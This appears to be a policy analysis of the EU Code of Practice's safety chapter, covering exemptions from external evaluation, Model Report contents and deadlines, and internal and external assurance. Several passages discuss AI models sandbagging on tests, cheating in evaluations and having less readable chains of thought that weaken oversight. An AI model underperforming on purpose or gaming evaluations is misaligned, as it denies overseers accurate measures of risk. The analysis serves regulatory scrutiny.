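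The text does not clearly allow or forbid such a chain. A reference released after July 2025 must have completed the full risk assessment. The company could argue that a release that properly used an exemption meets this condition, since the exemption is part of the rules. But Appendix 2.2 requires a model whose claim fails to complete "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment. This implies that an exempt model has left parts undone, so it should not qualify as a reference. The recitals support this stricter reading because they call for the whole Chapter to be interpreted in light of its objective of assessing and reducing systemic risk.

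If the AI Office accepted the looser reading, the condition that gains must not materially increase the risk would do little to stop the drift, because it compares each new model only with its immediate reference and so misses the accumulated increase. The safety margin would stop it only if the company treated uncertainty as a reason not to claim the exemption. A company that required a clearly lower score would send the first of the ten releases to outside evaluators. If it instead dismissed every half-point rise as measurement error, it would never send any, even though ten rises in a row are extremely unlikely to be chance and should be reasonable grounds to suspect a real increase.

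Risk tiers offer some protection because their thresholds stay fixed when the reference model changes. If the company's top cyber tier starts at 35% on this benchmark, the tenth release reaches it and needs that tier's safeguards. But no outsider would have checked the ninth release's score of 34.5%, which kept it below the tier.

A simple remedy is to compare every release with the last model that external evaluators tested. If the company disregarded total gains of up to two points over that model, the fifth release, at 32.5%, would need external evaluators. The Chapter contains no such rule, but a Signatory could add one to its Framework.

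### When the reference stops being safe

A claim can also fail after the new model is on the market. Researchers might find that better tools double the number of attacks the reference model can carry out, giving the company reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risk was never acceptable. That model then no longer counts as a safe reference. For each model that relied on it, the company has six months either to find another safe reference that the model matches or to treat the model as subject to the whole Chapter and do everything the company had skipped, including external evaluation.

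If the reference lost its status on 1 February 2027, the company would have until 1 August. That is generous, because a public call for evaluators of 20 business days followed by 20 business days of testing takes eight weeks. Choosing evaluators and agreeing contracts would add some time.

The six months apply only to the missing parts of the assessment. Measure 4.2 still requires the company to act if it can no longer determine that a model's risks are acceptable. If the researchers' tools work just as well on the newer model, the company may have to restrict or withdraw it long before August. It must also update the Model Report within a reasonable time if the reasons it gave for releasing the model no longer hold.

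### When no evaluator can be found

A company with no suitable reference model needs external evaluators, but it may search in good faith and find none. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which covers outside assessment of leading AI companies, warns that the small number of qualified assessors may limit how well the Code's requirement works in practice. The failed-search exemption applies if the company made "early search efforts" and promptly notified the evaluators it identified.

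The Chapter's example of a search effort is a public call open for 20 business days. It does not define "early", but a company can work out when to open the call by counting back from its launch date. The hypothetical company that plans to release its model on 7 June 2027 needs evaluators to start on 3 May. If it allows four weeks to choose them, check their security and sign contracts, the call must close by 2 April and therefore open by 8 March, thirteen weeks before the launch. If it opened the call on 3 May instead, it would still be collecting applications at the end of the month, and could hardly blame a shortage of evaluators for not having them in time.

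A company can start its search on time and still end up without an evaluator because it gives notice too late. If the company chooses a university team in early April but doesn't tell the team until 20 May, the team may have other work and will certainly lack the time to test properly. The company had identified a qualified evaluator, so its own delay is the reason it has none.

An exemption claim is harder to judge when the company offered evaluators poor terms. A company might advertise in good time but offer only one week of access through an ordinary customer account, with a ban on publishing anything, and every qualified team might decline. The company could say that it met both conditions, since the exemption mentions searching and notifying but not the quality of the offer. But Appendix 3.5 separately requires it to give evaluators adequate access, information and time. The company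 therefore would not have offered the evaluation that the Chapter requires, and the AI Office would have good reason to reject its claim.

Less extreme offers will cause real disputes, because the Code does not define "appropriate" access and because, as Charnock and colleagues accept, wider access could strain companies' staff. Payment is also unsettled, since Appendix 3.4 calls for adequate staffing and engineering budgets but sets no fee. Companies hold most of the bargaining power. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that they keep "substantial contractual leverage" over the terms of evaluations, and a company that expects to be excused if talks collapse has even more.

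A company that genuinely fails to find outside testers must still account for the extra uncertainty from the missing tests when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The company in the earlier example treated its top cyber tier as starting at 35%, partly because outside testers had raised its models' scores by about ten points in the past. Suppose it has no outside testers this time, and its own team measures 33%. With the usual margin, the model is below the tier. If the company widens the margin by five points because no outsider has tried to get a higher score, the tier starts at 30% and the model needs the stronger safeguards.

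The Chapter does not set the size of this adjustment either, so the company would have to defend its figure in the Model Report, along with its account of the search.

### What else the similarly-safe status removes

A failed search excuses the company only from external evaluation under Appendix 3.5. Similarly-safe status goes further.

| Duty | Removed? | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| External evaluation before release | Yes | For each risk on which the model qualifies |
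| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Yes | For each risk on which the model qualifies |
| Model Report update every six months | Yes | Only if the model qualifies on every identified risk |
| Public summary of the Model Report | Yes | The Chapter does not specify whether one risk is enough |
| Public summary of the Framework | Yes | Only if all the company's models qualify |
| The company's own evaluations | No | Still to the Chapter's full standard |
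| Deciding whether risks are acceptable, and adding safeguards | No | |
| Model Report to the AI Office | No | Must justify the claim, and needs updating if its reasoning fails |
| Other monitoring after release | No | |
| Serious incident reports | No | |

The sensible reading is that a company is exempt from publishing a summary of the Model Report only if the model qualifies on every risk. Otherwise, the company could withhold its findings on cyberattacks because the model was no better than its predecessor at manipulation.

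The exemptions in the upper half of the table reinforce each other. If a model qualifies on every risk, no outsider tests it before release, no outsider has a right to free access afterwards, and the company need not publish a summary that might lead someone to question its claim. Independent researchers can still test the public version as ordinary customers, but they won't get the version without safeguards. The AI Office may be the only outside body that sees why the model qualified.

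### Small firms and models weaker than open ones

The Chapter also makes allowances for small and medium-sized enterprises and for small mid-caps, the next size up, based on their resources rather than their models' risk. These companies may give less detail in their Model Reports, as far as their size and capacity require. They can assign oversight of systemic risk to one member of the supervisory board instead of a committee. They may also ask the AI Office for help with external evaluation and with giving outsiders access after release, but the Office doesn't have to provide it.

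Being small does not excuse a firm from external evaluation. This is the right rule, because a model that can help someone build a weapon is equally dangerous whether its developer employs 50 people or 50,000. A small firm that cannot find an evaluator has to meet the same conditions as Google to claim an exemption for a failed search, and asking the AI Office for help early would be good evidence that it tried to find one.

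Commitment 6, on security, has a separate exemption for any model that is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. A company need not protect the less capable model against theft under that Commitment. A thief would gain little by stealing it, since a more capable model can already be downloaded.

The open model used to claim the security exemption does not have to be safe, so a model can qualify for one exemption but not the other. If a company's model is slightly weaker than a downloadable model that is dangerously good at hacking, the company can skip the security measures but still needs external cyber evaluations, because a dangerous model cannot be a safe reference. A model that matches the company's own safe but unpublished predecessor may be exempt from external evaluation but still need protection from theft if it outperforms every model that is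 free to download.

"Inferior" is also ambiguous, since it could refer to overall performance or to particular capabilities. A model might be worse than the open model at almost everything but better at designing viruses. Comparing overall averages would exempt it from security measures even though its ability to design viruses would make it worth stealing, so the company should compare the capabilities relevant to each risk.

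A "marginal-risk" clause in a company's Framework covers cases where the company considers pushing ahead because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe system. This is separate from both exemptions. Unlike a similarly-safe claim, which depends on the other model being safe, it applies when the other model may be unsafe. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the AI Office told Signatories in July 2026 to use marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

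### Loophole or sensible economy

In *GPAI Code of Practice*, an analysis for the organisation ALLAI, Muller and Teilhard De Chardin count the requirement for independent assessments among the Code's strengths, "although potential loopholes remain". They also object that providers decide for themselves which systemic risks are acceptable. Muller took part in the drafting as an expert and broadly supports the result.

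The similarly-safe exemption is the more worrying of the two exemptions because the provider chooses the reference model, writes the risk scenarios, picks the benchmarks and decides which gains are minor. External evaluators are most useful for finding what a provider has missed, yet a model is more likely to qualify for this exemption if the provider misses a difference between it and the reference model. Sandbagging makes this worse, because a model that deliberately underperforms on the provider's tests can be exempted from the external tests that might have exposed it.

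Scoring rules could have the same effect. METR's standard rule for scoring cheating gave GPT-5.6 Sol by far the lowest of its three time horizons, 11.3 hours. If a reference model that did not cheat had a time horizon of 20 hours, the new model would appear weaker. Appendix 2.2 would not let a company rely on that comparison alone if it knew about the cheating, but the company might not know.

The case for the exemption starts with the number of models. The chairs drafted the Chapter assuming that only 5 to 15 providers would be subject to it, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the compute threshold within a few years. *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025), a brief co-written by an AI Office official, put the number at about 33 in July 2025. Because one provider can have several models, that figure is not as far from the chairs' assumption as it looks, but hundreds of models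 would be harder to reconcile with it.

Testing 33 models for the four specified risks would take 132 external evaluations. Ten qualified teams, each doing one evaluation at a time and taking 20 business days for each, would need a little over a year. For 300 models, they would need nearly ten years. The number of teams is hypothetical, but any realistic number would face a similar backlog, and spending a month on a model weaker than last year's keeps evaluators from testing a new one that might be dangerous.

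The chairs preferred to solve this by raising the threshold, basing it partly on capabilities, or letting providers contest the classification quickly. Until the threshold tracks the frontier more closely, the similarly-safe exemption partly solves the problem. It also fits the Chapter's principle that scrutiny should be proportionate to risk and that companies need not repeat assessments that still hold. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) similarly interprets Measure 1.2 as requiring more extensive evaluations depending on the results of lighter ones.

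It is reasonable to use quick tests to decide which models need more intensive ones, provided the quick tests reliably catch dangerous changes and someone other than the provider occasionally checks. The problem is that providers apply this principle themselves. The benchmarks may meet the first condition for a model that is plainly weaker than its reference model, but they are much less convincing for a flagship model that the company describes as a minor update.

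The failed-search exemption is easier to defend, because without it a shortage of evaluators could block a release even if the company had searched hard for one. It should also become harder to use if the AI Office's planned scoring of evaluators produces a group of recognised organisations, because a company that contacted none of them will struggle to show that it searched properly.

No provider is publicly known to have claimed either exemption. This is only weak evidence that none has, since providers send their justification to the AI Office and a similarly safe model needs no public summary. A claim could also go unnoticed in a long technical document. Prović describes the Code as requiring external evaluations "under specific circumstances". The Code requires them by default, with exceptions, but outsiders currently cannot tell whether Prović's description is accurate in practice.

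The AI Office could settle some of this without a new Code. The European Commission says that the Office will review the Code at least every two years and may issue guidance on its concepts in the meantime. Any change to the text goes back to the Signatories, who may decline to sign the new version. Guidance could set a numerical threshold for "negligible", require comparison with the last externally tested model, and ask companies to announce when they rely on an exemption. A one-sentence announcement would be enough and would reveal no trade secrets.

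## Reporting the results in the Model Report and other records

Whether a Signatory hires outside evaluators or claims an exemption, it has to explain its decision in its Model Report to the AI Office. Measures 7.1 to 7.5 of the Chapter set the report's contents, Measure 7.6 covers updates, and Measure 7.7 sets the deadlines.

Many developers already publish a "system card" with each new model, describing the model and its safety tests. In *The EU Code of Practice* (2025), Siméon Campos, founder of the risk management organisation SaferAI, describes Model Reports as basically system cards for the AI Office. The main difference is that the Chapter lists what goes into a Model Report, rather than leaving the choice to the company.

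### Explaining the decision to go ahead

Under Measure 7.1, the company describes the model's design, training and abilities, and how people use it or will use it. It also lists the versions it is releasing or using and how their safeguards and risks differ. Evaluation results are hard to interpret without this list, because a score of 2% on hacking tasks may apply only to a version that refuses most requests. The company also includes the rules it wants the model to follow, the topics the model should refuse and the system prompt, so the AI Office can tell whether an odd answer in a test was a failure or intended behavior.

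Measure 7.2 requires a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. The invented company from earlier sections set its top cyber tier at 50% of tasks and, with a 15-point margin, treats it as starting at 35%. If its new model completes 120 of 400 tasks (30%) without safeguards, reporting only that the model is below the tier would be accurate but not detailed enough. The company should also explain how it chose the 15-point margin, disclose that the 95% confidence interval reaches 34.5%, and explain why it is willing to release a model so close to the 35% threshold.

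The company must then state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. It could write that the justification fails if new tools raise the score to 35% or if the model gets unsupervised access to the internet. These conditions are far more useful than "if capabilities change significantly", because the company must update the report when a listed condition comes true and a conclusion it relied on no longer stands. A company that wants fewer updates has a reason to prefer the vaguer wording, but the benefit is limited because Measure 7.6 lists other grounds for an update that don't depend on how the company words its conditions.

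Finally, the company describes how it made the decision, including whether and how the external evaluators' findings informed it. It can comply by writing that the findings did not change the decision, but it would have to defend that statement to the AI Office if the external evaluators had measured 41% and its own team 30%.

### Reporting the test results

Measure 7.3 covers the evidence. The report must contain "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks", and for each evaluation the company explains:

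- how it ran the evaluation, and which tests and tasks it used
- how it scored the answers
- how it elicited the model's abilities
- how the scores compare with human performance (where applicable), between versions of the model and between test settings

The scoring rule can matter more than anything else on this list. METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating. A Signatory with a similar result would have to disclose its scoring rule. If it had also calculated results under other rules, "all results" should cover them, because they would change how a reader understands the risk. But the Chapter does not require it to calculate them.

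The company also compares the risk when safeguards are in place to the risk from the fully elicited model. The comparison shows the AI Office how heavily the decision relies on the safeguards.

The results come with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. In a hacking test, a sample might be the full record of one attempt, with every command the model typed. Five samples are enough to show what the tasks looked like and whether the model had working tools, but they can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model cheats in 10% of its attempts, five random samples will contain no cheating 59% of the time. The Office would need 29 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, or 299 if the model cheats in 1% of attempts.

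The Chapter partly makes up for this by requiring the company to include any records that materially inform the understanding of a risk, so it can't leave out a cheating attempt it knows to be important just because the random draw missed it. The AI Office can also ask for a "sufficiently large number" of further samples. But the company still draws the samples, and nobody else can easily tell whether the draw was random. It would be safer for the company to give the Office a numbered list of all attempts and let the Office choose the samples.

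The report describes the access and other resources that the internal and external teams received. For the external teams, the company can instead arrange for the evaluators to give this information directly to the AI Office when the company delivers its report. The evaluators' own account is better evidence, because a company might write that the evaluators had twenty business days, while the evaluators might add that the model was unavailable for six of them.

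The remaining parts of Measure 7.3 concern safeguards, security and the company's plans for the model over the next six months. Under Measure 7.5, the company also reports anything that materially changes the wider risk landscape, such as a new design that greatly improves efficiency. Another of the measure's examples is a chain of thought that has become harder for people to read. Evaluators use the chain of thought to look for sandbagging, so losing this check would weaken the next round of tests for every risk.

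The Chapter sets no layout for reporting these results. Christoph (2026), in *The EU’s Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance*, urged the AI Office to publish a shared template before enforcement began in August. Each evaluation summary would state the version tested, the evaluators' credentials and access, the elicitation methods, the statistics, the hazards covered and the known limitations. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then judge a test without repeating it. Without a common format, Christoph expects every jurisdiction to design its own and companies to have to prepare five different packages.

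Much of this information has to be in a Model Report anyway, so the extra work would be small. The statistics are the most valuable addition, because Measure 7.3 doesn't expressly require confidence intervals. Christoph accepts that different test methods can reveal different risks and wants to standardise only the reporting. Even so, a template can encourage companies to do no more than fill in the boxes, which would be especially bad for open-ended testing.

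### Including the evaluators' own reports

Under Measure 7.4, the company includes in its Model Report "any available reports" from its external evaluators and outside security reviewers. Including them must respect existing confidentiality obligations and leave the evaluators in control of the publication of their findings.

Some reports will properly be left out of the Model Report. If a government laboratory tests a model on nuclear weapons and classifies its findings, the company may never see them and could not lawfully pass them on. The confidentiality condition is easier to abuse when the secrecy comes from the company's own contract. A contract that bars both sides from showing the report to anyone would seem to count as an "existing" obligation, even though the company helped write it. Trade secrets may be a good reason not to publish a report, but they are a poor reason to withhold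 it from the AI Office, because the company can waive a contract that protects only its own trade secrets, and Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Office to keep what it receives confidential.

A Signatory can include an external evaluator's report only if the evaluator has written one. When Google DeepMind let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Pro, its own staff wrote the reports. A Signatory that did the same would have no evaluator's report to include.

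Measure 7.3 limits the damage in both cases because it calls for all relevant results, with no exception for those outsiders produced. The AI Office should therefore learn that an external team measured 41%, but it might not learn that the team thought another week would have produced a higher figure.

The company may also have no samples from external tests to hand over, because Appendix 3.5 stops it from storing the tests' inputs and outputs without the evaluators' permission. The Chapter expressly provides for direct submission to the AI Office only for the description of access and resources. A careful company would therefore use the contract to get permission to pass on a random selection of samples or to have the evaluators send one to the Office themselves.

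Two reporting rules cover the use of external evaluators, and both have gaps. A company that used no external evaluator must show that it met the conditions for one of the two exemptions, and a company that used at least one must explain its choice of evaluator.

The explanation must be "based on the qualification criteria", which Appendix 3.5 lists as expertise, information security and an agreement to protect confidential information. Independence comes from the glossary and is not on that list. A company could therefore explain that its evaluator has five virologists and encrypted servers without mentioning that the company supplies 60% of the evaluator's income. The AI Office can ask about the income, but would have to think to do so.

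The other gap arises when a company uses external evaluators for some risks but not others. For example, it might hire them to test for cyber risks but search for one to test for manipulation and find nobody. Read literally, the Code does not require the company to justify the missing evaluator, because the duty to explain applies only "if no independent external evaluator was involved". But the duty to use external evaluators applies to each risk separately, so the duty to explain their absence should too. The recitals on interpretation support this reading.

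The company also doesn't have to say which evaluators it left out. In September 2026, ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* cited a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to withhold their newest models from UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. Neither company had confirmed this to ITPro. UK AISI's director did confirm that no organisation outside the US had access to an earlier Anthropic model, Mythos 5.1, at its release. If a Signatory replaced UK AISI with an American evaluator for this reason, it would have to show that the new evaluator was qualified, but it would not have to explain why it had stopped using an experienced one.

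### When the report is due

The company must give the AI Office access to the report by the time it places the model on the market, which is Monday 7 June 2027 for the invented release. The report must be unredacted except where national security laws that apply to the company require redactions, and a government request alone would not justify them.

The company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days later, by Monday 28 June, if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company provides an interim report without delay. The Chapter does not specify how the Office makes this judgement or how long it takes, so the company should ask well before 7 June.

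The interim report needs to contain only the information in Measures 7.2 and 7.5, namely the reasons for going ahead and any changes to the risk landscape. For three weeks, people could be using the model while the AI Office had the company's conclusion and safety margins but no task descriptions, samples or evaluators' reports. The Office would therefore be unable to see how the company arrived at the 30% it considers acceptable.

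A practical argument for the delay is that it keeps the company from having to rush its documentation. In the worked example, the external evaluators finish on 28 May, which leaves the company five business days before launch day to study the findings, make its decision and write everything up. The delay also postpones only the paperwork, because the company must still complete the full risk assessment before release. The interim report would be more useful if it also included the main scores and the external evaluators' conclusions, which the company must already have by then.

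### Keeping the report up to date

A Model Report describes a model that may soon change. Under Measure 7.6, the company updates it if there are reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification for accepting the risks. Besides the conditions the company listed itself, examples include:

- material changes in what the model can do or tends to do, or in its tools and computing power
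- material changes in how people use it or build it into products
- serious incidents or near misses involving this model or a similar one
- developments that cast doubt on the original tests, such as much better evaluation methods

Evidence that a company gathers from real use after release can therefore reopen a report.

If a company deliberately makes a change, it must complete a new full risk assessment and finish updating the Model Report before releasing the change. If it did not choose the change, it has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish the update.

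The AI Office may still receive the update after the change is public, because the company has five business days from confirming an update to deliver it. Suppose the company decides to connect its model to a web browser, confirms the updated report on Monday 30 August 2027 and makes the browser available on Wednesday 1 September. The update is not due until Monday 6 September. The company could also seek the 15-day delay, which applies to updates as well as first reports.

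A company must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months if the model is among its most capable on the market. For the June release, the update is due by 7 December 2027, counting from the release. The text doesn't make clear whether the six months run from the release or from delivery of the first report, so 7 December is the safer date even if the company delivered that report on 28 June.

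This deadline triggers another full risk assessment. External evaluators may have to evaluate the model again, unless their earlier work is still appropriate or an exemption applies. The company can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed since the last report, if the model counts as similarly safe on every identified risk, or if the company will release a more capable model in less than a month. For example, a more capable model due on 20 December would excuse the company from an update due on 7 December. If the release then slipped to March, the company would no longer be excused and should deliver the overdue update.

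Each update to the Model Report includes a changelog that explains how and why the report has changed. Readers can use it to see whether the company lowered a risk estimate because of new evidence or changed the argument to fit an old conclusion.

### What downstream companies and the public get

The full report goes only to the AI Office. Companies that build products on the model rely instead on the Model Documentation Form in the Code's Transparency chapter. A Signatory can use the Form or record the same information in its own format.

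The Form marks every item as intended for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream companies. As under Article 53, only downstream companies get their items without asking. The AI Office has to request its items, stating a legal basis and a purpose. National authorities have to go through the Office. The same fact can appear at different levels of detail, depending on the reader:

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream companies |
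|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | To at least two significant figures | Range | Range |
| Computation used for training | To at least two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Not provided |
| Training time | Days, including hardware days | Range of months | Not provided |
| Intended or restricted uses | Description | Description | Description |
| Hardware needed to run the model | Not provided | Not provided | Description |

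The Form has no field for safety evaluation results. A firm building a hospital assistant would learn from it how much text the model accepts and what sort of data it was trained on, but not how often the model helped with a cyberattack in tests. If the firm asks for more, the provider must supply the additional information the firm needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, normally within 14 days, while protecting trade secrets. That could include a test result relevant to the hospital assistant, but the firm has to know what to ask for.

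The public is entitled to the least information. Measure 10.2 requires a Signatory to publish summaries of its Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. A summary of a Model Report must describe the assessment results and the safeguards at a high level. The Signatory removes anything that would weaken its safeguards and protects sensitive commercial information.

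The company makes the first judgement about what it needs to publish. Outside researchers can spot a flawed test that both the company and the AI Office missed, and downstream firms can add their own protections if they know where a model's safeguards are weak. A company might argue that sending everything to the Office is enough, but that would ignore these benefits. For a flagship model near the top of a risk tier, it is hard to see how a company could show that publishing nothing was adequate. But the Measure gives no example of when a summary is necessary and sets no deadline for publishing one.

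### The records behind the report

The company holds some documents and gives them to the AI Office only on request. Measure 10.1 requires detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, how the model fits into larger AI systems, the evaluations and their results, and the safety mitigations. The company must keep these for at least ten years after placing the model on the market, which for the invented release means until at least 7 June 2037. The Transparency chapter applies the same ten-year period to old versions of the model documentation.

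The company must also record its key decisions on systemic risk and its reasons for choosing a particular state-of-the-art method. It need not keep these records in one place as long as it can compile them on request. The sentence on ten-year retention comes before this requirement, so it is unclear whether the ten-year period applies to decision records. It is also unclear whether the company must keep complete test logs as well as a description of the tests. The Office's right to request more samples would be of little use if the company had deleted the logs, so a cautious company would keep both the decision records and the complete logs for ten years.

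These decision records partly answer a criticism in Martino Lena (2026), *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, which argues that nobody compels companies to disclose, as decisions, their positions on what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. That claim is too strong for Signatories. If a company stopped its cyber tests after 400 tasks, that choice may well count as a key decision, and the company has to justify its final judgement in the Model Report in any case. But the AI Office sees the underlying record only if it asks, the company decides which decisions were "key", and the public does not see it. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without prescribing how companies make them.

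### Comparing GPT-5's public record with Measure 7

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) compared companies' published documents with a draft of the Code and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures. It did not assess whether any company complied. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded at about the same time that the Chapter's minimum standard goes far beyond industry practice. The two findings are compatible because five companies can each follow part of a practice without any one company following all the practices.

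OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is a useful test case because its outside evaluations are unusually well documented. The middle column below draws on the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which compiled companies' disclosures. The comparison covers only the parts of Measure 7 that concern outside testing.

| Subject | On the public record for GPT-5 | What Measure 7 requires for the AI Office |
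|---|---|---|
| Versions | Evaluators received early checkpoints and final launch candidates | All released or used versions, with differences in risk and safeguards |
| Access | Two to three weeks at most, up to a helpful-only version | The access and other resources given to evaluators |
| Findings | OpenAI's summaries of key findings | All relevant results, with scoring, elicitation and random samples |
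| Evaluators' reports | METR published its full report | Any available report, subject to confidentiality |
| Choice of evaluators | Nine organisations, none described as testing for manipulation | Reasons for the choice, or for having no evaluator |

The public record is substantial, and its information on access is close to what the AI Office would need. Its coverage of the findings is the weakest part. OpenAI wrote its own summaries and showed them to the evaluators before release so they could confirm the facts. This catches errors, but a summary with every number right can still leave out the evaluator's main reservation. Readers can check OpenAI's summary of METR's work against METR's full report, but they have to trust the summary when an evaluator has published nothing.

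Outsiders also cannot tell what a company has left out. If it tests a model with three sets of tools and publishes the score from only one, that score may be accurate, but readers won't know about the other two. The company also selects any sample conversations in a system card. Outsiders can rerun some tests on the released model and discover that it refuses fewer requests than the company claimed, but this won't show what the model could do without its safeguards. They can read the company's reasons for going ahead, but they can't tell whether those reasons persuaded anyone at the time or whether someone wrote them afterwards.

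*Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists safety evidence before release and independent verification of safety claims as separate gaps in AI regulation. A published summary of a Model Report would help with the first but do little for the second, because only the company and the AI Office could compare the summary with the full text.

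## Who checks conduct and who measures capability

The Chapter requires much more outside involvement in measuring a model's capabilities than in attesting to the company's compliance. The table, based on the text by Samwald and colleagues, covers six things that need checking.

| What needs checking | Who produces the evidence | Must an outsider be involved? | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|---|
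| Framework adequacy | The Signatory | No; external assurance only "as appropriate" | The board or a similar body; the AI Office gets any resulting update to the Framework |
| Framework adherence | The Signatory | No | The Chapter names nobody; the AI Office can ask |
| Capabilities | The Signatory's team and independent external evaluators | Yes, unless an exemption applies | The AI Office, in the Model Report |
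| Effectiveness of safety mitigations | The same two teams, as far as model tests can show it | Yes, unless an exemption applies | The AI Office, in the Model Report |
| Security | Mainly the Signatory's security staff and the people they hire to attack its systems | An independent reviewer only if internal expertise is inadequate | The AI Office, in the Model Report |
| Decision to release | The Signatory's management | No, but the Signatory reports whether and how external evaluators' findings informed it | The AI Office, in the Model Report |

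Outsiders must normally test the model, but no outsider has to check whether the company keeps to its Framework.

External evaluators test safeguards as well as capabilities, because their work has to meet all of Appendix 3. But model tests cannot check some safeguards. Evaluators can try to get past a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents. If a company reserves its strongest hacking features for vetted customers, however, testing the model will not show whether the company actually vets them.

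The Chapter largely reflects the outside checks available when the experts wrote it, when outside testing of models already existed but outside auditing of conduct barely existed. Gomez, Buick and colleagues found in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) that companies commissioned evaluations of specific capabilities and obtained security certificates. They saw little evidence that assurance extended to company-wide governance or to compliance with safety frameworks.

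*Frontier AI Auditing* argues that testing models in isolation is not enough. It warns of "abstraction errors", in which an assessor examines one component and draws a conclusion about the whole organisation. Risk also depends on computing hardware and on how the company makes decisions, and a model can cause harm without reaching a customer. Three of the Code's drafters, Yoshua Bengio, Anka Reuel and Markus Anderljung, are among the paper's many listed authors, though being listed does not mean an author endorses every claim.

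### Risk assurance under Measure 8.1

Measure 8.1 divides responsibility for systemic risk into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Assurance means giving the board, or another suitable independent body, evidence about whether the company's ways of assessing and reducing risk are adequate.

The arrangement resembles the "three lines of defence" that many large companies use. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) describes the research team as the first line, the risk management team as the second and internal audit as the third. The head of research reports to the chief executive, while the chief audit executive reports to the board, so an auditor who finds that a launch broke the rules doesn't have to report this to the person who wanted the launch.

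An internal audit team works for the company but stays out of the activities it reviews. In principle it can see everything, which few outsiders can. Gomez and colleagues note that the Code lets companies choose how to staff this work. A company can use its own employees, put an internal head of audit in charge of outside specialists, or outsource all of it.

Measure 8.1 lists internal and external assurance providers among the levels of the organisation that share these responsibilities, but in both cases only "if available". It then describes an arrangement that creates a presumption of fulfilment, meaning that a company that adopts it, as appropriate for its risks, counts as meeting the Measure. For assurance, the arrangement has four elements:

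- The company makes a suitable person or body responsible, such as a chief audit executive or a sub-committee.
- An internal audit function, or an equivalent, supports them.
- The internal assurance activities are appropriate.
- External assurance supports them too, "as appropriate".

To rely on the presumption, a company needs internal audit or something equivalent, which the basic rule does not require. A company without either can still comply, but it would have to show that its own arrangement is good enough. Smaller firms can rely on periodic assessment by the supervisory board, for example when it approves the firm's Framework assessment.

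These conditions mostly concern how the company is organised. A company could appoint a head of audit who never looks at a test log, and the AI Office would have to argue that the audits weren't "appropriate". Measure 8.2 helps the auditor somewhat by requiring the company's management bodies to oversee the allocation of appropriate staff, money, information and computing power to everyone with a responsibility under Measure 8.1. An internal auditor who doubts a test result therefore has a claim to the computing time needed to rerun it.

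### What "as appropriate" requires

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, which the EU's Publications Office released on 28 October 2026, examines how to interpret Commitment 8. It focuses on Measure 8.1, which it identifies as most in need of clarification. Its legal analysis covers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the provision. It also covers two principles of EU law, proportionality and *effet utile*, the latter of which favours a reading that gives a provision practical effect. The report then draws on best practices from other safety-critical industries to set priorities for companies, with a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

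Those methods help determine when a company needs external assurance. The Chapter's glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk. On the ordinary meaning of those words, a company cannot skip an outside audit merely because it prefers not to have one, but it can skip one if internal audit would be enough.

The surrounding text favours companies. Appendix 3.5 makes external evaluation the default and requires a company without an external evaluator to justify itself in the Model Report. The drafters did not write the assurance clause the same way, and no provision requires a company to explain why it has no outside auditor.

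The purpose of the Measure supports more outside involvement. A board relies on its internal auditors to find out what management has missed or hidden, but may struggle to tell whether those auditors have become too friendly with management. The principle of *effet utile* also supports this, because the reference to external assurance would have no effect if such assurance were never necessary.

The strongest candidates for conduct checks are companies whose models would be too dangerous without safeguards that staff have to operate. A company relies mainly on test results when it releases a model because the model is too weak to help with a cyberattack. If it instead relies on vetting customers and watching for misuse, its case depends on whether staff do those jobs every day. Similarly, Appendix 3.3 requires more thorough testing of the safeguards on which the decision depends most.

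A company that hires an outside auditor might still not produce what the AI Office needs. Measure 8.1 refers to assurance about the "adequacy" of processes and does not mention adherence. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) distinguishes compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its framework, from adequacy reviews, which check whether the framework and the way the company applies it can control the risks. A process that nobody follows is hardly adequate, so the Measure arguably covers both, but a company could still cite the wording to justify an audit that doesn't check adherence.

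The Measure also refers only to "external assurance providers". It omits the phrase "independent external", which the Chapter defines in its glossary and applies to evaluators and security reviewers. Read literally, the Measure would allow a consulting firm that helped write a Framework to audit it too.

The auditor's findings go to the board. A company has to include some outside reports in its Model Report, but not auditors' reports. If an auditor finds that a company skipped half its safety checks, the AI Office may therefore have to request the report to see it.

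### Independent reviews of security

Under Appendix 4.5, a Signatory obtains assurance that its security measures can withstand the attackers it has said it will protect against. It brings in independent external reviewers "if internal expertise is inadequate". The Signatory itself judges whether its expertise is adequate, and a security team that lacks expertise may not realise it.

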